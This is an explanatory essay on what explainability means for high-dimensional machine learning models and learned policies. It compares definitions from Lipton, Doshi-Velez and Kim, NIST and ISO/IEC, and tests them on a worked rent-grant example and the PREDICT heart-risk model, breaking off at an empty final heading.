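# What explainability means for high-dimensional machine learning models, and why acceptable explanations depend on domain and audience

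## What is a learned policy, and what is there to explain about it?

Explainability in machine learning is a model's capacity to be explained to someone, such as the engineer who built it, the official who relies on it, or the person whose application it affects. Governments have a particular interest in explainability because public authorities usually owe people an account of actions that affect them. Since about 2020, researchers have trained models in simulated economies to set income taxes and public health restrictions. Each of these models is a learned policy, a rule fitted by machine learning that maps observed conditions to an action, such as setting a tax rate.

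### Models, parameters and dimension

A model is a function that takes in numbers and outputs a number or a choice. It differs from an ordinary formula because a programmer fixes only its general form, and a training procedure then uses data to set the remaining constants, called parameters. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes parameters as knobs. Training starts with the knobs at random settings, then repeatedly takes some examples and turns the knobs so that the model does better on them.

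The same chapter gives the example of a house described to a model by four numbers (floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, minutes' walk to the centre of town). The length of that list is the dimensionality of the data, which here is four. If the model predicts the price by multiplying each number by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant, it has five parameters, and anyone can read the weights as amounts of money per square foot, per bathroom and so on. The chapter's larger example is a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, which takes 120,000 numbers because every pixel needs one each for red, green and blue.

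The number of inputs and the number of parameters can grow separately. The four numbers for the house could instead be fed into a neural network, a function built in layers, where each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. With two layers of a thousand units each, the network has slightly more than a million parameters but still only four inputs. A model is high-dimensional if it has so many inputs or so many parameters that a person cannot consider them all together. There is no agreed number at which this begins, but some models clearly qualify. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar (2025) points out that one prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, and sees no chance of a human following them.

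### Two senses of "policy"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that produces policies. At each step, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the function from observations to actions, or often to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. In chess, an example from *Introduction*, the only real reward comes at the end of the game, so training has to assign credit to individual moves. People choose the reward, the environment and the form of the function, but nobody decides what the resulting rule should be, so there is no record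 of anyone's reasons for it.

In politics, a policy is a government's rule for what it will do, such as how much tax each person pays. In reinforcement learning, it is the rule of behaviour for any agent, such as a warehouse robot. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) call the word "overloaded" in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* and reserve "policy" on its own for the government's rule. Their project, the AI Economist, deliberately combines the two senses by making the government one of the learning agents. In the version described in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a simulated government can change the marginal income tax rate in each bracket at the start of every tax year. Simulated workers respond by working, trading or gaming the tax, and both sides learn. The government's behaviour rule is a deep neural network.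 Its inputs include trading activity but not the workers' skill, and its reward is the gain in social welfare.

One consequence is easy to miss. The tax schedule that comes out of this network is a short list of rates, and a taxpayer could learn it in a minute. The function that produced the list, and that might produce another list next year under other conditions, is something no taxpayer could read. So whether the government's policy is simple depends on whether one means the schedule or the network. (Trott and colleagues, in their work on pandemic restrictions, chose a much simpler function, whose weights fit in a chart.)

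### Four things a person may want explained

Imagine a city that pays an emergency rent grant. Officials have trained a policy in a simulation of the city's tenants. It takes three inputs and computes a score:

score = 0.5 × monthly rent − 0.25 × monthly income + 50 × number of children

The city pays the grant if the score is 100 or more. A tenant with a rent of £800, an income of £1,500 and one child scores 400 − 375 + 50 = 75, so the city turns her down.

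The tenant may ask why the city refused her. The answer concerns one decision: her income took 375 points off her score, which left her 25 short, and she would have got the grant with an income of £1,400. Even a single decision can have more than one right answer. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning, stresses a finding from psychology that people who ask "why this?" nearly always mean "why this rather than that?", and that the relevant cause depends on the alternative they have in mind. If the tenant wants to know why the city refused her but paid her neighbour, who has the same rent and income, the answer is that the neighbour has a second child.

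A tenants' association would more likely ask how the city decides these cases in general. For this policy, the one-line formula is a complete answer. The association can use it to work out what would happen to any tenant, including those who haven't applied, but not why a child counts for 50 points rather than 80.

The reason for the 50 lies in how the officials trained the rule. Suppose they set the reward for each simulated month at one point per family still in its home, minus a penalty for money spent, and based the simulation on five years of eviction records in which families with children fell behind on rent sooner. The 50 results from those choices and from any mistakes in the records. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that understanding why a model has the rules it does requires explanations of its development as well as of the model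 itself. In its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly separates outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular decision, from process-based ones, which cover the governance of the system through its design and deployment.

Knowing the formula and how it was trained is not enough to judge whether the rule is good. A councillor could know the formula and every detail of its training, including the eviction records, and still object that the grant should go to the poorest tenants, whether or not they have children. The councillor wants a justification, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines as an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the decision was actually made. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, adopts much the same distinction. Conversely,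 if a trial found that evictions halved under the grant, someone who had never seen the formula could still count that in the rule's favour.

In practice, people judge a rule by whether its description sounds right. Giving more help to people with higher rent sounds right, so the rule seems fine. Selbst and Barocas think people usually rely on intuition in this way without noticing, and that it is a poor guide here because much of the appeal of machine learning is that it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition.

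Researchers have studied these questions very unevenly. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted the methods by what they explain. They counted 192 papers on the policy as a whole and 105 on single actions, but only 17 on how training produced the policy. Two small groups covered the agent's objective and sequences of actions within one episode. No group addressed whether the policy is good, which is perhaps unsurprising, since it's hard to see how a technical method alone could settle that.

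Rachum and colleagues also consider how to explain patterns across decisions, which fall between the single decision and the whole rule. Their example is a music recommender that plays the same song for one query in ten. The song is fine each time, so only the repetition needs explaining. Similarly, a policy for the rent grant could make refusals that each look sensible, yet lead the city to turn down nearly everybody in one district. Rachum and colleagues propose defining such a pattern as a function that takes a policy and returns a number, higher the more strongly the policy shows the pattern, so that one can ask why the number is high. They did not build a method for answering that question.

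### Where the explanation comes from

The field has its own vocabulary for part of this. A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate the local kind with the reasons why a lender rejected a particular loan application, and the global kind with the key features that govern galaxy formation. (They add that local accounts suit someone who needs "a justification for a specific decision", so the word justification does not have one fixed use in this literature.)

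Explanations also differ in where they come from. The rent formula is an inherently interpretable model because its own form serves as the explanation. If the city replaced it with a neural network that takes 300 facts about each tenant, a printout of the network would help nobody. The city would need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. One such method changes the tenant's income in small steps and records what happens to the score. Another trains a second, readable policy to imitate the network and shows people the imitation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 54 works on learning a readable policy directly and 34 on learning a readable imitation of an opaque one.

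A post-hoc account can be wrong about the model. An imitation of the network may agree with it about most tenants and disagree about the one who is asking. The formula for the city's first policy can't be wrong in this way, because it is the policy. Many global accounts can also mislead because they average the model's behaviour over a dataset, as Molnar explains. If an extra child raises the score for half the tenants and lowers it by as much for the other half, the average effect is zero, and a chart of averages will look as if children make no difference.

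The two kinds of model also aren't sharply separated. Molnar would call only the simplest models, if any, entirely interpretable, and notes that even a linear formula with hundreds of inputs can be read only one coefficient at a time. Some post-hoc methods also reduce to simple arithmetic when applied to a readable model. For example, the tenant's income contributed −375 points. If the average contribution of income among applicants is −300, the Shapley value of her income is the difference, −75. Shapley values come from game theory, and researchers commonly use them to explain models they can't read.

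### The claim of 2021

In August 2021 Trott and colleagues listed explainability among the qualities a government would want in a learned policy. They write that "to build trust, learned economic policies should also be explainable or interpretable", using the two adjectives as synonyms. But they add that "there is no general consensus definition of explainability for high-dimensional machine learning models", that explanations are often specific to a domain, and that "their acceptability is prone to subjectivity". Some of these four claims could be true even if others were false.

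The link between trust and explainability could mean that people won't trust a learned policy without an explanation, or that they shouldn't. The passage doesn't make clear which is meant and gives no reference for either. Doshi-Velez and Kim, cited two sentences later, name exceptions to any general version of the claim. Postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance systems run without anyone explaining their outputs, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanation unnecessary where errors have no significant consequences or where a system has already earned trust through long study and real use.

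The claim that there is no agreed definition also lacks a reference, though support is easy to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that there was "little consensus" on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it, but they were writing about machine learning in general. If researchers can't agree on a definition for small models, high dimensionality is not the source of the disagreement, though it may make it worse.

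Only the claim about domains has a citation, again to Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose paper offers a set of hypotheses about it. They suggest that tasks may differ in the explanations they need according to how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and which part of the problem the designers failed to specify. Someone making a decision at a hospital bedside needs an explanation they can absorb quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing this with a large table of real tasks against explanation methods, with a measured result in every cell, but they did not fill it in. Several of their factors also describe the user rather than the field of work. The same hospital employs the clinician in a hurry and the ethicist who wants to know whether the decisions are fair, so some apparent differences between domains may be differences between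 audiences.

Trott and colleagues give no citation or evidence for subjectivity, and the word is ambiguous. Two tenants with the same knowledge and purpose might disagree about whether the city's answer was good enough, which would be subjectivity in the plain sense. A tenant and the city's auditor might also disagree, because the tenant wants to know what to change before she applies again and the auditor wants to know whether the rule is lawful. The city can foresee the disagreement between tenant and auditor and write an explanation for each, but it can't resolve the disagreement between the two tenants this way.

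## Why have researchers not agreed on a definition of explainability?

*Systematic Literature Review* (2025), a survey of research on education alone, lists 15 definitions of explainable AI. Some of them hardly differ. Two, for example, describe in almost the same words methods that let human experts understand an AI system's results. Others disagree about whether explainable AI is a field of research, a set of tools, or an ability that machines have. The number of definitions is therefore a poor measure of disagreement. A better test is whether two definitions lead to different answers about the same model, and the best-known definitions do, even for very simple models.

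### Lipton's categories

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that papers kept calling certain models interpretable without defining the word. Either everyone agreed on a meaning that nobody had written down, or the word had no clear meaning. Lipton read the literature and concluded that it had no clear meaning. (Lipton uses "interpretability" broadly, for explanations produced after training as well as for an understanding of the model's own workings.)

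Lipton separates transparency, meaning an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation. Transparency has three forms. One of these, simulatability, applies to the whole model and requires that a person be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a "reasonable" time. The rent formula meets this requirement because it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks human cognition is limited enough to keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. Even three orders of magnitude is a wide range, from one minute to almost 17 hours.

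Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. In the rent formula, for example, the 50 is the number of points that each child adds. Lipton warns against relying on this too much. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone could read that weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

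Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning offered no such guarantee. The guarantee would matter to an engineer who has to retrain the rent policy every year, but it wouldn't help the tenant who wants to know why the city turned her down.

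Post-hoc explanation provides useful information about a model without requiring knowledge of how it works. This information might be a verbal account, a picture or a set of similar past cases. In one of Lipton's examples, from reinforcement learning, one model chose the actions and researchers trained a second model to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. The second model therefore learned what people tend to say about such actions, which may not be why the first model took them.

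### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim started from a dictionary definition and defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, "in understandable terms to a human". This definition includes the person receiving the explanation, to whom Lipton's categories give little attention. But it depends almost entirely on what counts as "understandable", and they concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Their account of why people need explanations is more original.

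They argue that the need for explanation arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, which they distinguish from uncertainty. A missile's estimated location may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for it. With the rent grant, the city may not know how many families will fall behind on rent next year, but statisticians can estimate a range and officials can train the policy against all of it. The problem statement is incomplete if the reward counts families who keep their homes and nobody thought about those who do so by skipping meals. A margin of error won't reveal that omission, but a councillor who reads the formula might notice that it leaves out the cost of food.

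Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this kind. Scientists want knowledge, but nobody can fully define it. Engineers can't list every way in which a complex system might fail. A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. A clinical system may aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case. Lipton had made a similar point about hiring a year earlier. A company can train an algorithm to maximise productivity, but it can't directly optimise ethics or legality.

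If this is right, it partly explains why researchers have not agreed on a definition. People ask for explanations to cover whatever they failed to specify, which differs between applications. Once they specify a requirement, they may no longer need explanations to check it. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that researchers formalised fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work on both then flourished without interpretability. So explainability tends to be associated with requirements that nobody has specified precisely. However, an explanation exposes a gap only to a reader who knows what should be there, and knowing why people want explanations doesn't determine what counts as one.

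### The standards bodies

Later definitions explicitly include the audience. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, defines an AI system as explainable to a given audience if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". Standards bodies have since written their own definitions, which matter more than most because companies and governments may include them in contracts and procedures.

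The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two accounts of explainability that don't quite match. The earlier one, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". A system satisfies the first principle, Explanation, by supplying something of this kind, even if it is incorrect or unintelligible. The second, Meaningful, requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. The third, Explanation Accuracy, requires that the explanation correctly reflect the system's reasons or process, a property other researchers call faithfulness. The fourth, Knowledge Limits, requires a system to operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output.

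Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. A neuroscience professor will give a colleague all the technical details of a new finding but simplify it for an undergraduate, and the simpler version may leave out something important.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines "explainability" and "interpretability" separately. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and covers how the system reached a decision. Interpretability concerns what the output means, given the system's purpose, and covers why the system reached that decision.

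The most recent of these definitions is in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, a technical specification that two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published in September 2025. It uses explainability as the umbrella term for any property of an AI system that lets "a given human audience" understand why the system behaves as it does. An earlier ISO/IEC draft divides reasons into rationales and justifications. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision, while a justification is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it.

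### Four hard cases

These definitions sound alike until one applies them. Take four cases:

- the rent formula with its inputs renamed x₁, x₂ and x₃, so that nobody can tell which is the income
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a tenant, each depending on the last answer, and reaches a decision after 20 of them
- a complete printout of the weights of a neural network with a million parameters
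- a human caseworker who refuses the tenant and tells her that her income is too high

Lipton comments on cases like each of these. The other answers in the table follow from the wording of the definitions, and the researchers who wrote those definitions might dispute some of the answers.

| Definition | Unnamed inputs | Deep tree | Printed weights | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Yes | For one decision, not for the whole tree | No | No |
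| Decomposability (Lipton) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Yes | Not discussed | No | No |
| Understandable terms (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Depends on the reader | For one decision | No | Yes |
| Explanation principle alone (Phillips and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First three principles together (Phillips and colleagues) | Depends on the reader | For one decision | No | Doubtful |
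| Explainability in the 2023 framework (NIST) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explainability in the 2025 specification (ISO/IEC) | Depends on the reader | For one decision | No | Yes, if a justification is enough |

The formula with unnamed inputs is easy to simulate. Anyone can calculate its score by hand without knowing what it represents. Lipton's decomposability criterion rules out such models because it requires a person to be able to interpret each input on its own. So the definitions conflict even over a model with three inputs, and adding inputs makes the conflict worse. A draft of the NIST principles called some models "self-explainable". In their comments on it, Haga and Vickers of the Institute for Defense Analyses doubted whether a regression with thousands of variables would count as meaningful.

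The deep tree is the opposite case. Its questions are in plain language, and the city can print the 20 that led to any one tenant's decision. But a full tree that deep has more than a million end points, and nobody could take in the whole policy. Lipton suggests that simulatability may need two versions for this reason, one based on model size and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. He also thinks a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

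Nobody would accept the printout as an explanation. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost a year to compute one tenant's score from it. Yet the printout is complete and perfectly accurate. It satisfies NIST's first principle and, read literally, the definition in its 2023 framework, because it represents the mechanism. NIST can hardly have intended this, since the framework also recommends descriptions suited to the user's role, knowledge and skill, but that recommendation is advice about managing risk, not part of the definition. The ISO/IEC draft addresses this case directly, noting that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

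The caseworker is the most awkward case, because people usually regard a person giving reasons as the model for explanations. Lipton finds that humans have none of the three forms of transparency, and that how people make decisions may be quite separate from how they explain them. Phillips and colleagues reviewed psychological research that supports this. In experiments on "choice blindness", for example, participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. The caseworker's answer is therefore easy to understand but may not be accurate.

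Under the ISO/IEC draft, by contrast, the caseworker's answer could count as an explanation even if it was invented afterwards, provided that the tenant's income was sufficient grounds to refuse her. Such a justification is enough if she only wants to know whether the city had adequate grounds, but she needs the rationale if she suspects that the caseworker refused her because of her surname. Lipton mentions evidence that university admissions staff have cited virtues such as "leadership" when the real reason was race or gender.

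### What people say when asked

In *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues describe a one-day workshop they ran with the Partnership on AI, a research organisation whose partners include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. The 33 participants came from five countries and included 15 machine learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. Fifteen worked for companies, 12 for non-profits and six in academia. The organisers put them into mixed groups of five or six and asked each group to agree on a definition of explainability.

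Bhatt and colleagues report three of the answers. In the first, explainability gives stakeholders "a summarized sense of how a model works" so that they can check whether it serves its purpose. In the second, explainability is always for a particular stakeholder, in a specific context and with a chosen goal, and it brings that person's mental model closer to the model's behaviour. In the third, it lets people interact with models "to make better decisions than either could alone". These definitions would have to be tested in different ways. A caseworker might learn to predict every refusal by the rent policy, which would satisfy the second definition, but still not make the better decisions that the third requires.

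According to Bhatt and colleagues, all the definitions shared four elements: the context in which people use the model, the stakeholders, the interaction (the goal that the model and its explanation serve), and summary (the idea that an explanation should compress the model into digestible pieces). This seems generous, since the answer about better decisions doesn't include summary. Even if every group accepted the four elements, they would have agreed only on what a definition should cover. One policymaker called the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it focused on exposing a model's insides without a clear objective.

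Researchers and practitioners also differ in how they use the basic terms. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language technology, about two-thirds in industry and the rest in academic research. Ten took interpretability to concern the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output. Ten took explainability to concern the model's outputs and decisions. Seven thought the two words were interchangeable, so at least two of them must also have defined interpretability as being about the model itself. Terminology varied more among the researchers than among the practitioners. The sample is small, and Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from it.

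The interviewees' most common usage is nearly the reverse of NIST's, in which explainability is about the mechanism and interpretability is about the output. A city that asked a supplier for an "interpretable" rent policy might get either a description of the network's inner workings or an account of what each refusal means, depending on the supplier's usage. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) instead reserve "interpretable" for models whose logic is open by design and small enough for people to follow, and use "explainability" for post-hoc methods.

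Disagreements like these are only about words, and a glossary at the front of the contract would settle them. But in the hard cases, people who had agreed on all their terms could still disagree about whether the caseworker has to give the real reason.

### One concept, several, or one for each group

In almost every definition of explainability, a person comes to understand something about a system. This leaves open whether the person must understand the whole tree or just one path through it, and whether an explanation must be true. More precise definitions have to choose, and they choose differently. Simulatability admits the formula with unnamed inputs and excludes the deep tree as a whole, while decomposability does the opposite. It's hard to see either one as an early version of the other, which makes it less likely that explainability is a single concept that nobody has defined well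 yet. Doshi-Velez and Kim did set out to "chart a path toward the definition", and their remarks on fairness and privacy suggest what they hoped to gain from one.

Lipton argues that "interpretability" refers to more than one concept. This fits the evidence better because it explains why the verdicts in the table conflict, and why people in the interviews could tell two ideas apart while disagreeing about what to call them. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense and then show that the model meets that standard. The weakness of his scheme is that it does not explicitly account for the audience. A time that is "reasonable" or an explanation that is "intuitive" for a statistician may not be for a tenant, so the meaning of each of Lipton's concepts also varies by audience.

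In *Social construction of XAI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue that a single definition is "neither feasible nor desirable" at this stage. They borrow a theory from the sociology of technology, in which the groups that use or are affected by a technology shape what it becomes. For example, some early bicycles were deliberately built without brakes because the young men who rode them wanted the thrill. Other groups wanted other things, and over many decades some designs, such as equal-sized wheels, became standard while others died out. This process is called closure.

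Ehsan and Riedl think the field has not yet settled on what explainability means. Researchers who work on answering questions in text often treat an explanation as more text that supports the answer, while those who work on images may use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the output. Early work was mostly for developers and data scientists, and Ehsan and Riedl argue that if the field had fixed a definition then, later work for people without technical training would have had less room to develop.

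Ehsan and Riedl reject the charge of "definitional relativism". In their view, authors may not mean whatever they like by explainability, and should state who the stakeholders are and what they need, then justify the meaning they have chosen. In practice this is close to Lipton's advice, except that it also considers the audience. Ehsan and Riedl also believe the field already broadly agrees on its goal, which is to make AI systems understandable enough for people to take informed action.

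One problem with the bicycle analogy is that a rider soon finds out whether the brakes work, whereas someone given a false explanation may never learn that it is false. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a related point about deep learning, where useful methods also came before theory. Researchers could measure whether their predictions were improving, but explainability has no such clear measure of progress. This difference also weakens Ehsan and Riedl's observation that AI has advanced without an agreed definition of intelligence.

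The other problem is that the groups have unequal power. People who disliked bicycles without brakes could buy another kind, but the tenant can't choose another city's rent policy, and the city and its supplier decide what explanation she gets. If each group defines explainability for itself, the city and supplier's definition is likely to prevail. Requiring them to justify their choice helps her only if somebody can reject the justification.

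On balance, Lipton is right about what the disagreement consists of. Ehsan and Riedl offer a good account of why it persists, which is that different groups need different things and have little reason to give up the meaning that suits them. Still, some meanings serve a given purpose better than others. For a tenant who suspects discrimination, an unfaithful explanation is bad, whichever research community it came from.

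### What it costs to leave the question open

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% contained any formal definition of what explanations should achieve.

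Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who had used 40 different methods in total. Respondents mentioned feature attribution 24 times, across 16 methods. Some methods for the same task contradict one another, and without a stated goal it is difficult to say which is right. Eight of the 34 said they hadn't known which method to choose, and 15 said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the lack of definitions for much of this, although they accept that some of the variety may reflect different tasks.

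Studies of users have the same difficulty. If one experiment measures "understanding" by asking people how well they understand a model, and another by asking them to predict its output, their results aren't comparable. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of such studies, calls for precise definitions of terms like this as the first step towards comparing methods across studies. The lack of clear definitions also causes legal problems. Some of the industry experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed found it hard to comply with new rules such as the EU's AI Act because they couldn't tell what the rules required.

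People still use the methods. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. However, people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they have misunderstood.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want each paper to specify what it explains and to whom, precisely enough that a test could show it had failed. They don't propose waiting for one general definition. They say counterfactual explanations already meet this standard of precision. Such an explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. If only the tenant's income may change, the smallest change is the drop from £1,500 to £1,400, and anyone can check it by running the policy again.

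## Can a mathematical definition settle the question?

A counterfactual explanation is easy to check because it makes one narrow claim about one decision. Since 2025, several groups have tried to define explainability in general just as precisely, mostly with tools from graph theory and category theory. If one of them has succeeded, people can test models against that definition instead of arguing about what the word means.

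An older definition shows what these groups have to deal with. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), Sokol and Flach write it as an equation:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". Transparency is the information about a model that a person can see. Reasoning turns that information into understanding, but only given what the person already knows. To reason about the rent formula, for example, the tenant has to know that a negative weight lowers her score. Few people can reason unaided about a drawing of a deep decision tree, so Sokol and Flach suggest having an algorithm do some of the reasoning, for example by finding a similar case that the tree decided the other way. They also cite research in which drawings of decision trees misled people without technical training. These people could see the whole tree,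 but they lacked the background knowledge to read it and assumed that the question at the top was about the most important input.

Nobody can calculate anything with this equation because none of its terms has a unit. The later proposals replace the terms with things that people can test, and background knowledge is the hardest term to replace.

### Explaining every part and every combination

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if some explanation of it is accurate, is in language the audience understands, and achieves its purpose. The paper also offers a test for inherently interpretable models, which it calls "inherently explainable".

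The test treats a model as a diagram of boxes and arrows, where each box is an input or a calculation and the arrows carry numbers between them. Someone has to attach an annotation to every part, consisting of a hypothesis about what the part does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. The rent formula has three inputs, a box that computes the score and a box that compares the score with 100. Its annotations could be:

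- Each extra £10 of monthly rent is worth 5 points (evidence: the weight of 0.5).
- Each extra £100 of monthly income is worth minus 25 points (evidence: the weight of −0.25).
- Each child is worth 50 points (evidence: the weight of 50).
- The city pays if the score is 100 or more (evidence: the rule itself).

Someone who knew only these four facts would have the numbers 400, −375 and 50 for the tenant but would not know what to do with them. Merry and colleagues therefore require further annotations for combinations. The rent policy needs only one, which is that the city adds the three amounts and compares the total with 100. The form of the formula is the evidence for this annotation, and the policy passes once it is included.

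The evidence must come from a method the audience accepts as adequate, whether a proof, an experiment or a computer check. This evidence concerns only what the model does, and Merry and colleagues stress that a model can be inherently explainable and still be wrong about the world.

They next consider a linear formula with 10,000 inputs. Each input is easy to annotate, and the annotation for the combination, that all 10,000 contributions are added together, is true. But they think that annotation would tell most audiences only that the model is linear. If the inputs fell into meaningful groups, such as blood tests and medications, one could explain each group and then how the groups combine. Arbitrary inputs may have no such groups, and then the explanation probably fails.

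Merry and colleagues accept decision trees because someone can annotate each path and then say that exactly one path applies to any case. For the tree that is 20 questions deep and has more than a million end points, that statement is as short and as true as the one about 10,000 inputs. The diagram therefore gives no reason to accept one and reject the other. That judgment depends on what a particular audience gets from the explanation.

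Merry and colleagues make a different case against most dense neural networks. A small network with 336 connections has more than 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections, and nothing in its layout indicates which subsets do something a person could describe. This makes the search hard, but it may still succeed, so the argument doesn't prove that no explanation exists. They present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. (One of their formal definitions uses "iff", which would make the criterion necessary as well, but they argue only for the weaker version.) A regulator could therefore use the criterion to approve a model but not to reject one.

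### The PREDICT heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues apply their criterion to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Researchers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients. It has 12 predictors, including age, smoking and blood pressure, and three interaction terms, which let the effect of one predictor depend on another. The formula is

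risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

where S is the chance that a reference patient gets through five years without such an event, and η is a weighted sum of the ways in which the actual patient differs from the reference. For women S is 0.9832, so the reference woman has a risk of 1.7%. If she smoked, exp(η) would be 1.86 and her risk would be 1 − 0.9832^1.86, or 3.1%.

Merry and colleagues' explanation of PREDICT has 12 annotations for the predictors, four that combine them into clinical groups such as demographics and treatment, and one that combines the groups. They drafted the explanation with generative AI tools, checked it by hand against the original publications, and concluded that PREDICT is inherently explainable.

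At least two of the 12 annotations contradict their own evidence. Under the smoking hypothesis, former smokers have a risk 15–25% higher than people who never smoked, but the evidence beneath it gives 9% for women and 8% for men. Under the diabetes hypothesis, diabetes multiplies risk by about 1.4 at age 70, but the printed coefficients for women give η = 0.544 − 0.0223 × (70 − 56.1) = 0.234, which is a multiplier of exp(0.234) = 1.26. The multiplier for men is 1.21.

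The published explanation doesn't meet the criterion, which requires every annotation to be valid. The corrections are easy, so PREDICT itself very likely does meet it. Merry and colleagues make this distinction by calling a model explainable if a valid explanation exists, and explained once someone has produced and verified one. Their suggestion that readers who accept the case study are verifying it is more worrying, because a reader could have found the whole explanation convincing without noticing that former smokers' extra risk was about double what it should be.

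### Predicting what the model will do

Another group starts from what a person can do with a model. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning from the same inputs, reaches the same results. Their name for this is inference equivariance. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's numbers into the user's words. Then the requirement is

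τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let a person work out the answer. Mathematicians say a diagram of these two routes commutes if both always give the same answer.

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose meanings are unknown at first. Suppose that every object is either a zero or a one, and that x₁ means "is a one", x₂ means "is red" and the output means "is even".

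| x₁ | x₂ | Model's output | Output in words | Input in words | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Even | A red zero | Even |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Even | A zero, not red | Even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Not even | A one, not red | Not even |

The two routes agree in all three rows, but the equation has to hold for every input, and the table doesn't include a red one. A model that called red ones even would match the person in every row shown and still violate the equation. Checking the missing case is easy with two inputs, but the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable as inputs are added.

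If the routes agree for only some inputs, Barbiero and colleagues call the model partially interpretable. They also accept that "in principle, any function is interpretable", since one only has to find a translation and a user that satisfy the equation. This seems too generous, because a clerk with a complete list of a neural network's answers could satisfy the equation by looking up each one. Sokol and Flach would not count the clerk's lookups as understanding, because a person can reproduce a process without grasping it.

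### Four symmetries

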